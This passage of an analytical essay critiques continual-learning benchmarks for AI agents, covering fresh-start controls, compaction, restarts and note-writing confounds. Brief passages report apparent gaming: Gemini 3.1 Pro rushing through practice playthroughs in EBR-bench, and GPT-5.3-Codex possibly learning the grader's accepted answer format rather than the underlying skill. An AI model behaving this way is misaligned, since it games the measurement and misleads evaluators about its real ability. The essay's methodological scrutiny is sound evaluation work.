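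The 25.4% also depends on a maximum that no learner could reach. A perfect total in software repair would require the agent to fix every bug in one step, including the first bug in a project it has never seen. The poker maximum assumes that the agent knows its opponents before the first hand. The systems therefore achieved more than 25.4% of the learning that was possible. Unlike the game *Alchemy*, the benchmark has no ideal learner for comparison, so the true share is unknown.

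### Switching off saved state

*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests personal assistants that keep memories, files and written procedures between sessions. Every task begins in a new session with an empty context window, so the agent can benefit from earlier work only through what it saved. The benchmark runs each test task twice with the same model, prompt, tools and random seed, once with access to the agent's saved state and once without it.

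Saved state raised the average score of each of seven models in the Hermes agent framework by 0.13 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 gained the most, going from 0.51 to 0.75. Most of the gain came from remembering facts and replacing outdated ones, while reusing multi-step procedures added only 0.03 to 0.19.

In 6 of the 26 scenarios, the researchers put the reference material into the agent's store before the first task, so some of the gain does not come from learning through the agent's own experience. These scenarios test whether an agent looks things up at the right moment. Under the definitions used for the fresh-start control, material supplied in advance is part of the starting prior, so the control should have it too.

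Xue and colleagues also made five changes to Hermes to try to improve it, and their results show how a gain can grow without the agent getting any better. One change forces the agent to consult its saved state before answering any question that depends on earlier work. The table shows results with the model MiniMax-M2.7.

| Version | With saved state | Without saved state | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
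| Hermes | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Hermes with forced lookup | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Hermes with all five changes | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

Forced lookup produced the largest gain, but only because it lowered the fresh-start score even more than the score with experience. An agent with forced lookup and all its saved state did hardly better than the original Hermes with none. With all five changes, the score with experience was the same as before and the control was slightly lower. A developer who optimised for gain alone could end up choosing a worse product. (Xue and colleagues do not claim an overall improvement, because the gains varied by 0.04 and 0.06 between runs.)

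A gain can also come from something other than the memory being tested. *PAST-Bench* therefore includes extra tasks with irrelevant information, outdated memories or misleading procedures, to estimate how much an agent could gain through shortcuts. It also uses each agent's logs and saved files to score separately whether the agent saved, retrieved and used the right information. Hermes and another framework, nanobot, both gained 0.13 with the same model, but Hermes scored 0.64 on this measure and nanobot 0.57. The logs show only that the agent followed the expected steps, not that those steps caused its success. Xue and colleagues suggest a stronger test in which one saved item is deleted or corrupted to see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

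### Separating feedback from a library of skills

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. After each task, the agent sees the grader's feedback and can write or revise "skills", reusable instructions for later tasks. In the control, the researchers reset the agent's history and skills before every task. This control is essential because the tasks run from easy to hard.

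Across three models and five fields, agents scored an average of 0.44 when starting fresh and 0.51 with experience. Experience raised the score in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field. Guan and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the smaller differences between models or fields may be due to chance.

They then added a third condition for two of the models in three fields. The agent kept its conversation and the grader's feedback but could not write skills. On tasks where every version produced a valid answer, the average scores were:

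| What the agent keeps | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.469 |
| Conversation and feedback | 0.585 |
| Conversation, feedback and skills | 0.582 |

The middle row shows that the skill library added nothing on average, although it helped on tasks that require an exact answer and tended to hurt on open-ended ones. Comparing only the first and last rows would have suggested that the library worked.

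An agent can also use feedback from the grader to learn what scores well without getting better at the work. On healthcare questions that require an exact match, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex went from 0.32 to 0.86 with experience, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.75 from a fresh start. Some of GPT-5.3-Codex's improvement may be in medical reasoning, but some may come from learning the answer format that the grader accepts. Guan and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the gains on open-ended tasks. An experimenter could test this by giving the fresh-start agent a page describing the required format. Any remaining gain from experience would have to come from something other than learning that format.

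### A long sequence without a control

*Continual Learning Exam* has the most realistic material of these benchmarks but no fresh-start control. It consists of 120 tasks from professional work, each with five levels that build on one another. For example, an agent might review a chip design, diagnose a fault, repair it, check the repair for security and write a notice for customers. The agent must pass each level to unlock the next, and levels it never reaches count as failed. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of levels with one submission per level.

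This scoring rule makes the result hard to interpret as learning. An agent that never learns and has a 70% chance of passing each level it reaches would pass 39% of levels overall. With an 80% chance, it would pass 54%. A difference in starting ability can therefore produce a larger difference in the total, even without learning.

Counting only the levels an agent reached does not solve the problem. Of the tasks on which Opus 5 reached a given level, it passed 79% at level 1, 62% at level 2, 76% at level 3, 67% at level 4 and 80% at level 5. These rates show no clear trend, and even a rise would not show learning, because the levels differ in other ways. Later levels have more requirements, which should lower the rate, but the agent reaches them only on tasks that suit it, which should raise the rate.

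The researchers also reran the whole benchmark with feedback after a failed submission and one chance to revise. The median system passed 5.3 percentage points more levels. This increase combines the effects of the feedback and the second attempt, so it does not measure a gain from earlier tasks. They acknowledge that measuring that gain would take a separate comparison in which the agent returns to its initial state before each task. The benchmark already allows an agent to start at any level with the necessary files from earlier levels, which would help with a control within a task. Comparing an agent that starts at level 4 this way with one that has worked through levels 1 to 3 would show what the earlier work taught the agent, beyond the files it produced.

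### The same banking tasks four times

*Learning on the Job* (July 2026) measures learning over repeated attempts at 97 customer-service tasks from a bank. Another language model plays the customer. The agent can search about 700 policy documents, and it succeeds if it leaves the bank's records in exactly the right state. The researchers have a commercial interest in the result because they work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system under test. They released their data, including the outcome of every attempt.

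Every agent attempts all 97 tasks once before it repeats any of them. One version has no memory. The other two write lessons to a memory that starts empty. One of these is told only whether it succeeded, while the other also sees the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The table shows how many tasks each version solved with the model Mistral Large.

| Tasks solved out of 97 | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
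|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Memory, told only success or failure | 5 | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| Memory, shown the correct actions | 9 | 18 | 16 | 23 |

The first row is flat, so the tasks did not become easier. The agents with memory also have extra tools and a reminder to use them, which might have helped or hurt by themselves. But in the first column, all three versions start at about the same level, so these additions probably made little difference. Averaged over all four attempts, the success rate was 6.4% without memory, 10.3% with simple feedback and 17.0% with corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 started from a much higher level and also improved with corrections, from 24.8% to 39.7%. The researchers ran each version only once, so their margins of error do not cover variation between runs.

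The benchmark's usual measure of reliability would not have shown any of this. It is the share of tasks that an agent solves on all four attempts, and with Mistral Large it was 3.1% for every version. An agent that fails a task once, learns from the failure and then succeeds three times in a row gets no credit for that task.

The researchers also report that corrections let Mistral Large solve 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory. Some of these successes may be regression to the mean, because the researchers chose those 84 tasks because the agent had failed them without memory. A second run without memory would show how many of them the agent solves by chance. The averages over all 97 tasks don't have this problem, because nobody selected the tasks by their results.

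A more important limit is that the agent meets the same tasks again. After a failure with corrections, it must write a rule that copies the correct actions word for word, and the software rejects the rule if an important value is missing. This is close to saving the answer. According to the paper, the agent still has to recognise when a rule applies, because the simulated customer behaves differently each time. That is a fair point, and the agent still failed most tasks on its fourth attempt. But the first column of the table suggests that the lessons were narrow. By the end of the first pass, the store contained lessons from dozens of other banking tasks, yet chance variation could still explain any advantage of the agents with memory. Nearly all the measured benefit came from meeting the same task again, which resembles the practice effect when a person retakes an identical test.

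In a second experiment, the researchers swapped the stores that the two models had built from corrections. Each model could read the other's store but not change it.

| Model | No memory | With the other model's store |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 31.4% |

Mistral Large scored 28.9% with Sonnet's store, while Sonnet scored 24.8% with no memory. Someone who saw only those two scores would wrongly conclude that Mistral had the better starting ability. With its own store, Mistral averaged 17.0%, but that average includes the first attempt, when the store was nearly empty. It reached 23.7% on its fourth attempt, so the advantage of the borrowed store is smaller than it looks. Part of that advantage exists because Sonnet had solved more of the tasks and so had more to pass on, which is separate from how well each model writes and reads notes.

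The exchange shows that the lessons don't rely on the habits of the model that wrote them. The researchers also take it as evidence that the stores hold more than saved answers, but both models faced the same 97 tasks, so saved answers would have helped the other model too. A better test would keep the stores and change the tasks, using new customers whose cases depend on the same bank policies.

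## Benchmarks of repeated and extended attempts at one task

The banking agents had four attempts at each of 97 short tasks. Other benchmarks give an agent much more practice on a single hard task, either by making it start over many times or by letting it work for half a day. The task stays equally hard, so a rising curve cannot be due to easier problems, but it could still be due to luck, working speed, or the agent resuming unfinished work.

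### Replaying a board game

EBR-bench uses Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Models are unlikely to have memorised such an obscure game, and it needs little spatial reasoning, so weak vision should not limit them. Agents play only the first five in-game days, which take an experienced human two to four hours, and can complete up to 21 objectives. They have the rules, a card database and a map, and they can keep notes from one playthrough to the next.

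In the results Epoch AI published in July 2026, agents played 10 or 30 times and knew that only the last 20% of playthroughs counted. The scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs, far below an expert human's score of 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 only because they started higher. These estimates were noisy, with one to three runs per model.

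The agents' play also showed little sign of learning. Damage in this game removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round to this "fatigue" and gets about 15 rounds a day, while a player acting at random loses 3.5 cards per round and gets about 5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards per round and got fewer than 8 rounds a day, which left them little time to pursue objectives.

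The agents also explored very little. Players build a new deck before each playthrough, and the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest. There are 32 broad types of deck, but every agent used its most-used type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and some used no other type. Opus 4.8 tried about a quarter as many decks as the older Opus 4.1. An agent that never varies its deck can't find out that another is better, even if it could have used that information well.

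An agent can play more times without gaining more experience. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as possible to get to the ones that counted. Its fatigue per round was very low in those playthroughs, which could be mistaken for an improvement in tactics on a chart.

### Ten playthroughs against two

At the end of July, Epoch AI added a control. Each model plays a long run, usually of ten playthroughs, and a separate short run of only two. In the long run, the last two playthroughs count and the agent can use the others to learn. In the short run, both count, and the researchers instruct the agent to score as high as it can immediately. A run's score is the better of its two counted playthroughs, and

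learning score = score of the long run − score of the short run.

This is better than comparing the start and end of one run, because an agent that is still exploring in its first few playthroughs will score lower than its starting ability allows. During the short run, the agent has no reason to explore.

Taking the better of two playthroughs raises both scores through luck. If an agent's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 objectives, the better of two will average about 1.1 above the mean. This increase cancels out in the subtraction if scores vary equally in both runs. But if practice made an agent more erratic without changing its average, so that the standard deviation rose from 2 to 4, its learning score would be about 1.1 objectives. Also reporting the average of the two counted playthroughs would reveal that the agent's average had not improved.

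The short run isn't quite a fresh start either, because an agent can use what it learned in the first playthrough during the second. The learning score therefore leaves out some of the earliest learning. For a very fast learner, it could leave out most of the learning, as happened with the ideal player of *Alchemy*.

The first learning scores measured with this control were negative or indistinguishable from zero, which supported the July conclusion. By October, Epoch AI had reported that Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and that other frontier models had learning scores between 2 and 3. The new method alone can't explain these gains, because the earlier models showed none when tested with the same method.

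The 5-objective gain probably somewhat overestimates how much Opus 5.5 learns. Epoch AI tests models in several settings, and the largest of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck. Epoch AI has also cut its larger experiments from ten runs to five. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 objectives, the difference between the averages of two sets of five runs would have a standard error of about 1.3. Chance could then easily produce a gain of 2, but not a gain of 5.

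Ou's more recent *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The July finding was therefore accurate for the models of the time, but it no longer describes frontier models.

### One card that broke the game

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's page on its researcher Benjamin Ou. The card lets a player bypass much of the game's fatigue management and travel planning. Earlier models had used the card without making full use of it, although the best human player in Epoch AI's study had found the same trick.

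Epoch AI then removed the card from the game and from all the reference material. It accepted that the trick was legitimate, but wanted to measure how well models learn the whole game rather than whether they find "one weird trick". It also tested several other strong models with and without the card and found no significant difference in their scores, so most of the older results should remain comparable.

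Banning the card makes sense if the benchmark is meant to measure improvement from the short run to the long one. An agent that scores 21 out of 21 in the short run has no room to improve in the long one, so its learning score would be zero even if it learned very quickly. The ban lowers the starting score, so the benchmark can measure gains again. Still, finding a dominant strategy is a valuable thing to learn, and an employer would be pleased with an agent that did it.

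Astra's perfect scores also don't show whether it learned the trick by playing. It could have worked out the card's value from the card database before its first move, in which case its success reflects its starting ability, or it could have discovered the value by using the card. A short run with the card allowed would help distinguish these cases, especially if the researchers compared the first playthrough with the second.

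### A strategy guide as a substitute for experience

Epoch AI also gave some agents a strategy guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of. This tests whether an agent could play better if it already had the right lessons. In July the guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, depending on the model, so the agents had trouble carrying out advice as well as discovering good strategies.

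That conclusion weakened when Epoch AI rewrote the guide with a recommended deck and explicit steps, which produced a larger improvement. The first guide may have been hard to apply. The second is easier to follow, but it is closer to an answer sheet, so an agent can do well with it while understanding little about the game.

### The effect of compaction

Agents in EBR-bench produce far more text than fits in a context window. When the conversation reaches a set length, the system replaces it with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. This is called compaction, and it may happen several times in one playthrough. Afterwards, whatever the agent has learned about the game remains only in the summary or in its notes.

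Epoch AI compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction at a much higher threshold, about 90% of the context window for most models. The table converts the differences from percentage points into objectives.

| Model | Effect of the lower threshold (points) | In objectives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 | +0.1 |
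| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 | −2.5 |

Changing this setting shifted the scores of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 by as much as the learning scores that Epoch AI reported for most frontier models in October. The same change helped one model and hurt the other, so no single threshold is fair to both. For a while, Epoch AI ran every model at both settings and reported the better result. This avoids penalising a model for an unsuitable setting, but it raises the reported scores slightly, because picking the better of two noisy averages favours lucky results. Since late September, Epoch AI has used a threshold of 250,000 tokens for every model except the Fable series, which still runs at 90% of the context window.

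If the long and short runs use the same threshold, much of its direct effect on play cancels out of the learning score, but its effect on memory does not. A long run goes through many more compactions, and a poor summary can erase what the agent found out in an earlier playthrough. A low learning score may therefore mean that the agent learned nothing useful or that it lost what it had learned.

### What an outside audit questioned

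Generality Labs, an auditing organisation that Epoch AI hired, reviewed the first version of EBR-bench in July. It found the game "extremely well constructed" but was less satisfied with the benchmark as a test of learning, saying that it "may measure continual learning" without drawing out the best that agents can do.

The auditors wanted runs without notes or without compaction, to isolate the ways an agent can carry lessons forward. Epoch AI replied that agents could not practically play the game without either, and offered the two-playthrough control as an approximation. The control is a reasonable measure of the total gain from practice, but it can't separate the effect of notes from that of compaction summaries, because agents have both in the short run too.

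They also suggested many more playthroughs. Epoch AI tried runs of 18 but dropped them because the extra practice had little effect for its cost. That was in September, before the models that Ou identifies as the first to improve substantially, so repeating the longer runs with those models may be worthwhile.

Epoch AI chose not to make agents reorganise their notes, or to warn them before a compaction (when software summarises the conversation so far), because coping without such help is part of the ability it wants to measure. It found the argument for a common compaction method compelling, but kept each provider's own because customers would use that in practice. This makes the test fair for comparing the products people can buy, but one model's higher learning score may be due to its provider's compaction software rather than the model itself.

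### Why human gains need a different calculation

Epoch AI recruited 15 people from the benchmark creators' networks to play under similar conditions, and 13 stayed in the study. Each participant could play up to ten times, and the last two playthroughs were scored. Participants could stop early if they named their two scored playthroughs in advance. They earned $30 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores.

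An experimenter can't erase someone's memory of the game and then have them play a short run, the same obstacle psychologists face with practice effects. Epoch AI therefore measures human learning by subtracting a person's best score in the first two playthroughs from their best score in the final two. This may exaggerate the learning, because participants knew the early playthroughs didn't count.

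Suppose a player experiments in the first two playthroughs and scores 6, but could have scored 9 by playing seriously. If the player scores 12 at the end, the method used for humans gives a gain of 6, and the method used for AI agents gives a gain of 3. Epoch AI reviewed the records of play and saw nobody treating the early playthroughs as throwaways, so the real bias is probably smaller than in this example.

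Human gains can also include learning the rules, which Epoch AI estimates takes new players a couple of hours of effortful play. An agent has a version of the rules in its prompt from the start. However, some participants already knew the game and had less to gain. "Almost as much as humans" is therefore a rough comparison, but at least the bias from exploratory early play favours the humans.

### Working on one task for twelve hours

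EBR-bench agents replay the same game from the beginning, while *EdgeBench* (2026), by Zhu, Zhou and colleagues at the technology company ByteDance, has agents continue the same piece of work. Its 134 tasks include software engineering, scientific analysis and machine-checked mathematical proofs. Agents have at least 12 hours for each task, and a human expert would need an estimated 57 hours on average.

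An agent can test its work locally and submit it to a separate grader, which returns a score or more detailed feedback. The researchers also score snapshots of the work at fixed intervals to follow the agent's progress, without showing it the results.

They ran five models three times on every task and recorded the best-so-far scores. The averages were:

| Model | After 2 hours | After 12 hours | Rise |
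|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 9.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 | 7.7 |

Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.1 by 13.0 points after two hours and by 13.9 points after twelve, so the two improved by almost the same amount over the last ten hours. A two-hour test would have predicted most of the final ranking but missed how much DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell behind later.

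### What the smooth curve can establish

When Zhu and colleagues averaged the scores over all the tasks, the result closely followed a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale:

$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$

Here $t$ is working time, $S_{\max}$ is the score the curve eventually approaches, and $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to reach half of $S_{\max}$. A larger $\beta$ means more of the progress happens within a narrow range of times. The average $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.998.

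The log-sigmoid describes the data well, but a high $R^2$ is not surprising for an average of hundreds of best-so-far curves, none of which can fall. Individual tasks showed long plateaus and sudden jumps, so the smoothness comes from averaging, as it can with students' learning curves. Three other S-shaped curves fitted nearly as well, with typical errors of at most 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the log-sigmoid.

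Zhu and colleagues explain the curve with a model in which each success helps the agent achieve others. They treat a task as a network of small achievements, some of which the agent has already unlocked. If $x$ is the unlocked share, progress depends both on how much the agent can build on and on how much remains:

$\frac{dx}{d \ln t} = \beta x(1-x)$

The solution is the log-sigmoid. The derivation also assumes that larger tasks become available in a way that makes the logarithm of time the natural scale.

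But an agent that never learns can produce exactly the same curve. Suppose it keeps making independent attempts, and on each task it has a constant rate of success $\lambda$. The probability that it has solved the task by time $t$ is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. Some tasks are harder than others, so $\lambda$ varies. If it follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/t_{\text{mid}}$, the average over all tasks is

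$\int_0^\infty (1 - e^{-\lambda t})\, t_{\text{mid}}\, e^{-\lambda t_{\text{mid}}}\, d\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + t_{\text{mid}}/t}$

This is a log-sigmoid with $\beta = 1$. The curve flattens because the agent solves the easy tasks early and the hard ones remain. Other distributions of difficulty can give any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, but not above 1. Solving the formula for the published averages after 2, 4 and 12 hours gives rough values of $\beta$ between 0.4 and 1.1 for the five models. Repeated attempts without learning could therefore produce very similar curves.

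The formula may still be useful for forecasting. When Zhu and colleagues fitted it to the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the remaining scores with a typical error below one point for every model. This was not a very demanding test, because the averages rose by only 2 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12. A forecaster doesn't need to know whether learning is the cause to predict how an agent's score will change overnight, but does need to know this to predict whether the agent will do better on its next task.

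### Whether learning speed doubles every three months

Zhu and colleagues also claim that agents' learning speed doubles roughly every three months. They measure learning speed as the points an agent gains in two hours of work. It rose about eightfold in the 221 days between the releases of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The three-month figure comes from a trend fitted to the two best models at each date.

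They recognised that a better model might simply know more. To reduce this problem, they used 18 tasks on which the models had similar first scores, averaging 6.9 out of 100. But similar first scores do not imply similar prior knowledge. A first submission may be a crude draft, and two agents can get the same low score even if only one already knows how to improve it.

For example, suppose two agents start on a scheduling problem by submitting a simple solution that scores 7. One of them then spends an hour programming a powerful optimisation method it knew from training and reaches 40. It may have learned nothing from the feedback. Its prior knowledge did not affect the first score, much as the trained features in Raghu and colleagues' networks had no effect until the examples arrived.

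Choosing tasks by their first scores can also introduce regression to the mean. If a stronger model normally starts higher, some of its low first scores on these tasks will be due to chance, and the return to its usual scores will look like faster learning.

Points per hour also depend on how fast an agent works. Suppose an agent follows the log-sigmoid with $\beta = 1$ and would take 40 hours to reach half its maximum. After two hours, it has reached 4.8% of the maximum. An agent that takes the same steps twice as fast has reached 9.1%. Its "learning speed" is nearly twice as high, although it learns no more from each piece of feedback. Faster servers or a more efficient harness could produce this difference, and GPT models ran in Codex while the others ran in Claude Code.

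Zhu and colleagues reply that not all newer models submit more often, and that a larger share of newer models' submissions improve on their best score. This is evidence that newer models don't just make more attempts, but it doesn't isolate learning. An agent can run many local tests between submissions, and a more skilled agent would make better submissions even without feedback. Measuring the gain per test result, with the number of tests held equal, would come closer to isolating learning.

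There is good evidence that newer agents make much more progress in two hours on these tasks, but much weaker evidence about how much of the increase comes from learning. The doubling can't continue for long on this scale, because an agent that starts at 7 can gain at most 93 points.

### One long run against six restarts

Repeated attempts can raise a best-so-far score by luck, so Zhu and colleagues ran a restart control on 17 tasks with Opus 4.8. One version of the agent worked continuously for 12 hours. The other made six two-hour attempts, with nothing carried over between them, and only its best result counted. The continuous run averaged 43.0, and the restarts averaged 36.1.

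The 6.9-point difference, about 11% of the room for improvement that the restarts left, is evidence that something the agent carried forward helped. It is a much better measure than the rise in the agent's own curve. But the agent in the continuous run kept its unfinished work as well as its knowledge, and some of these tasks require thousands of lines of code. An agent that has written half of a program after two hours can write the other half in the next two without having learned anything, while a restarted agent has to begin again.

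The difference also leaves out some learning, because a restarted agent can learn from feedback for up to two hours before it loses everything, and whatever it learns raises the control score. The 6.9-point difference is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much the agent learned in 12 hours.

An experimenter could separate the effect of saved work from that of experience by adding two more versions. In one, the agent would keep the files from the previous two hours but lose the conversation and any notes. In the other, it would keep the conversation and notes but start with an empty workspace.

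| | Without the earlier work | With the earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Without conversation and notes | 36.1 (measured) | Not measured |
| With conversation and notes | Not measured | 43.0 (measured) |

If the agent with only the files reached 43, experience outside the files would have added nothing. The separation would be imperfect, because a program can contain what an agent has learned. For example, in a task that reconstructs the signal of two merging black holes, an agent built on GPT-5.5 spent an hour searching for better estimates of the source masses, and one component of its score rose from 64 to 89. The finished program contains those estimates, which the agent discovered through feedback.

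Progress in the same run was uneven. Over 12 hours, the agent's best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, but only 27 of its 224 submissions raised it by at least 0.1 points. Feedback on the separate components let the agent find and focus on the largest remaining error. This looks like learning within a task, but some of what the agent learned may apply only to this grader and this signal. Giving it data from a different merger, with its old program removed, would test whether it had become better at the analysis.

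Zhu and colleagues also compared Opus 4.8 with context windows of 200,000 and one million tokens on 42 tasks. The larger window gave a lead of 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. If it helped mainly by preserving lessons from many hours earlier, the lead should have grown during the run. It more likely helps with recent work, for example by reducing how often the agent has to continue from a summary. Even this may not generalise, since GPT-5.5 did better on EBR-bench when compaction happened earlier.

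### Counting actions in unfamiliar games

*ARC-AGI-3*, the test made up of small games without instructions, compares agents with people by the number of actions they take, not by time. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes this as a measure of how much experience with a game a player needs. An agent therefore gets no advantage from running on a fast server or from trying thousands of moves to reach the goal.

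Scores have risen quickly. OpenAI's table, which the software company Vellum reproduces, gives 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%. The programmer Simon Willison points out that Astra achieved this in a harness OpenAI supplied, and scored 62.7% in the benchmark's default harness. The 99.9% is therefore not directly comparable with scores from the default one.

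Astra scored 37 points higher with OpenAI's harness than without it. The harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations, which lets the model reuse earlier work. The run with the harness also cost less ($19,000 instead of $26,000). The two runs resemble a comparison with and without carried state, but the harness changed both the saved reasoning and the handling of long conversations, so it is unclear which mattered more.

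ARC Prize reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out a solution. Counting actions makes the players' amount of experience comparable, but not their prior knowledge. A player who recognises a familiar type of puzzle needs fewer actions than one who has to discover how it works, and Gemini's knowledge of the ARC colour code shows that models can bring very specific knowledge to these tests. The count also leaves out thinking between actions. An agent that compares hundreds of possible moves before making one gets the same score as a player who sees the right move at once.

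## The quality of an agent's notes as a confound

When an agent carries its experience forward in notes, its gain depends on how well it finds useful information, writes it down, retrieves the note into its context window at the right moment, and acts on it. Suppose a company has 100 unwritten rules. If an agent encounters 80% of them, writes down 70% of those, retrieves 90% of its notes when they matter and correctly applies 90% of what it retrieves, it follows about 45 of the rules. An otherwise identical agent that writes down 90% of the rules it encounters follows about 58. The second agent will seem to learn much better, although only its note-taking differs.

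A stronger model may write better notes because of its training. The gain from those notes still counts as learning during deployment, but when one agent gains more than another, the difference may come entirely from note-writing skill that the agent had before deployment. This matters because a new model often inherits an older model's notes, and its own writing skill can't restore what those notes left out.

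### Notes written before any experience

Some notes contain nothing the agent learned during deployment. A model can write sensible advice about processing invoices before it has seen any of the company's invoices, and reading that advice may improve its work. This improvement comes from the model's starting ability, but an experimenter who compares the agent only with a fresh copy that has no notes would attribute it to experience. The experimenter can prevent this by adding a control in which the agent writes notes before its first task and then works from them.

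*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) came close to running this control. Six models wrote skills (reusable instructions) for 20 kinds of task. A single agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used them on 100 variations of those tasks.

| Skills the agent received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 10.2% |
| Written in one pass from the instructions and an example | 30.4% |
| Revised after the writer tried the task | 31.1% |
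| Best combination of writer and method | 38.8% |
| Written by people | 74.5% |

Trying the task and revising the skills added less than one point on average. An experiment with only the first and third rows would have seemed to show a 21-point gain from experience, but nearly all of that gain came from skills the models could write without feedback.

The best machine-written skills closed 45% of the gap between no skills and human-written ones. Zhong and colleagues widened that gap by keeping only tasks that the agent usually failed without a skill and that a model could solve with the human-written one. The 38.8% for the best machine-written skills is also the highest of 24 results, so luck probably raised it.

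Stronger models did not reliably write better skills. Averaged over the four writing methods, agents succeeded about 31% of the time with skills by either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and about 32% of the time with skills by either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3 Flash. Only the smallest model in each family wrote clearly worse skills. In one earthquake task, Opus wrote the name of a particular tectonic plate and a particular map projection into its instructions, which failed on variations of the task that needed a different plate or projection. Sonnet wrote instructions to look up the column names in the data.

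Getting an agent to use its notes is a separate problem. The agent used 84% of the skills from one method and 60% of those from another, but its success rate was 27% with both. Sonnet was the only model that read the skills, including those it wrote, so the experiment can't show whether notes work best for the model that wrote them.

### Crossing writers with readers

A crossed design addresses this by having each model read every model's notes. The experimenter gives models A and B the same record of past work, and each model uses it to write notes. Both then attempt the same new tasks with five kinds of notes. The scores here are invented.

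| Notes | Model A reads | Model B reads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 |
| Irrelevant, of equal length | 38 | 60 |
| Written by A | 46 | 66 |
| Written by B | 54 | 78 |
| Written by an expert | 60 | 84 |

B appears to learn far better than A, mostly because it writes better notes. With its own notes, A gains 6 points and B gains 18. When they swap notes, A gains 14 and B gains only 6.

To put numbers on this, let $s_{wr}$ be the score when model $r$ reads the notes of model $w$. The writer effect is the average benefit of replacing A's notes with B's:

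$W = \frac{(s_{BA} - s_{AA}) + (s_{BB} - s_{AB})}{2}$

The reader effect is the average benefit of replacing A with B as the reader of the same notes:

$R = \frac{(s_{AB} - s_{AA}) + (s_{BB} - s_{BA})}{2}$

In the example, $W$ is 10 and $R$ is 22. They always add up to the difference between the models' scores with their own notes, here 78 − 46 = 32. B already scored 20 points higher without notes, so only 2 points of $R$ come from using notes better. Of the 12-point difference in gain, 10 points therefore come from writing better notes and 2 from using them better.

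The interaction is the amount by which the better notes help B more than they help A:

$I = (s_{BB} - s_{AB}) - (s_{BA} - s_{AA})$

It is 4 points here. B may understand its own notes especially well, or it may get more out of any good notes. The expert's notes help to decide, because B had no part in writing them. They raise B's score by 24 points and A's by 20, the same 4-point difference, so B seems to be better at using good notes in general. (Epoch AI's strategy guide for EBR-bench served as expert notes of this kind.)

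The irrelevant notes show how extra text affects performance regardless of its content. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, compared answers with and without one stored web page, while keeping the other text the same. Moving the page to a different position changed about 10% of their verdicts on whether it helped. When they paired pages with random questions, adding the page corrected 11.8% of the wrong answers and made 14.5% of the right answers wrong. They did not test irrelevant text of the same length, and they acknowledge that they can't fully separate these effects from the effect of the content. In the invented example, irrelevant text lowers A's score by 2 points, so the content of A's own notes raises its score by 8 points rather than 6.

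If each model writes notes from its own past work, the writer effect also includes how well the model gathered experience. In the exchange of banking stores, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 had solved more tasks and so had more to pass on. The experimenter also needs several sets of notes from each writer, just as a study of learning needs several runs, because one set is a single observation of that writer no matter how many questions the readers answer from it.

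### Two small models exchange notes

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, carried out the central part of this design with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They generated 48 synthetic histories with 160 questions each. The answers were random codes that no model could know from training, so accuracy without memory was effectively zero and any improvement came from the notes. Each model compressed every history into notes, then answered the questions using its own notes and the other model's.

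| Notes | Llama reads | Qwen reads |
|---|---|---|
| Written by Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Written by Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |

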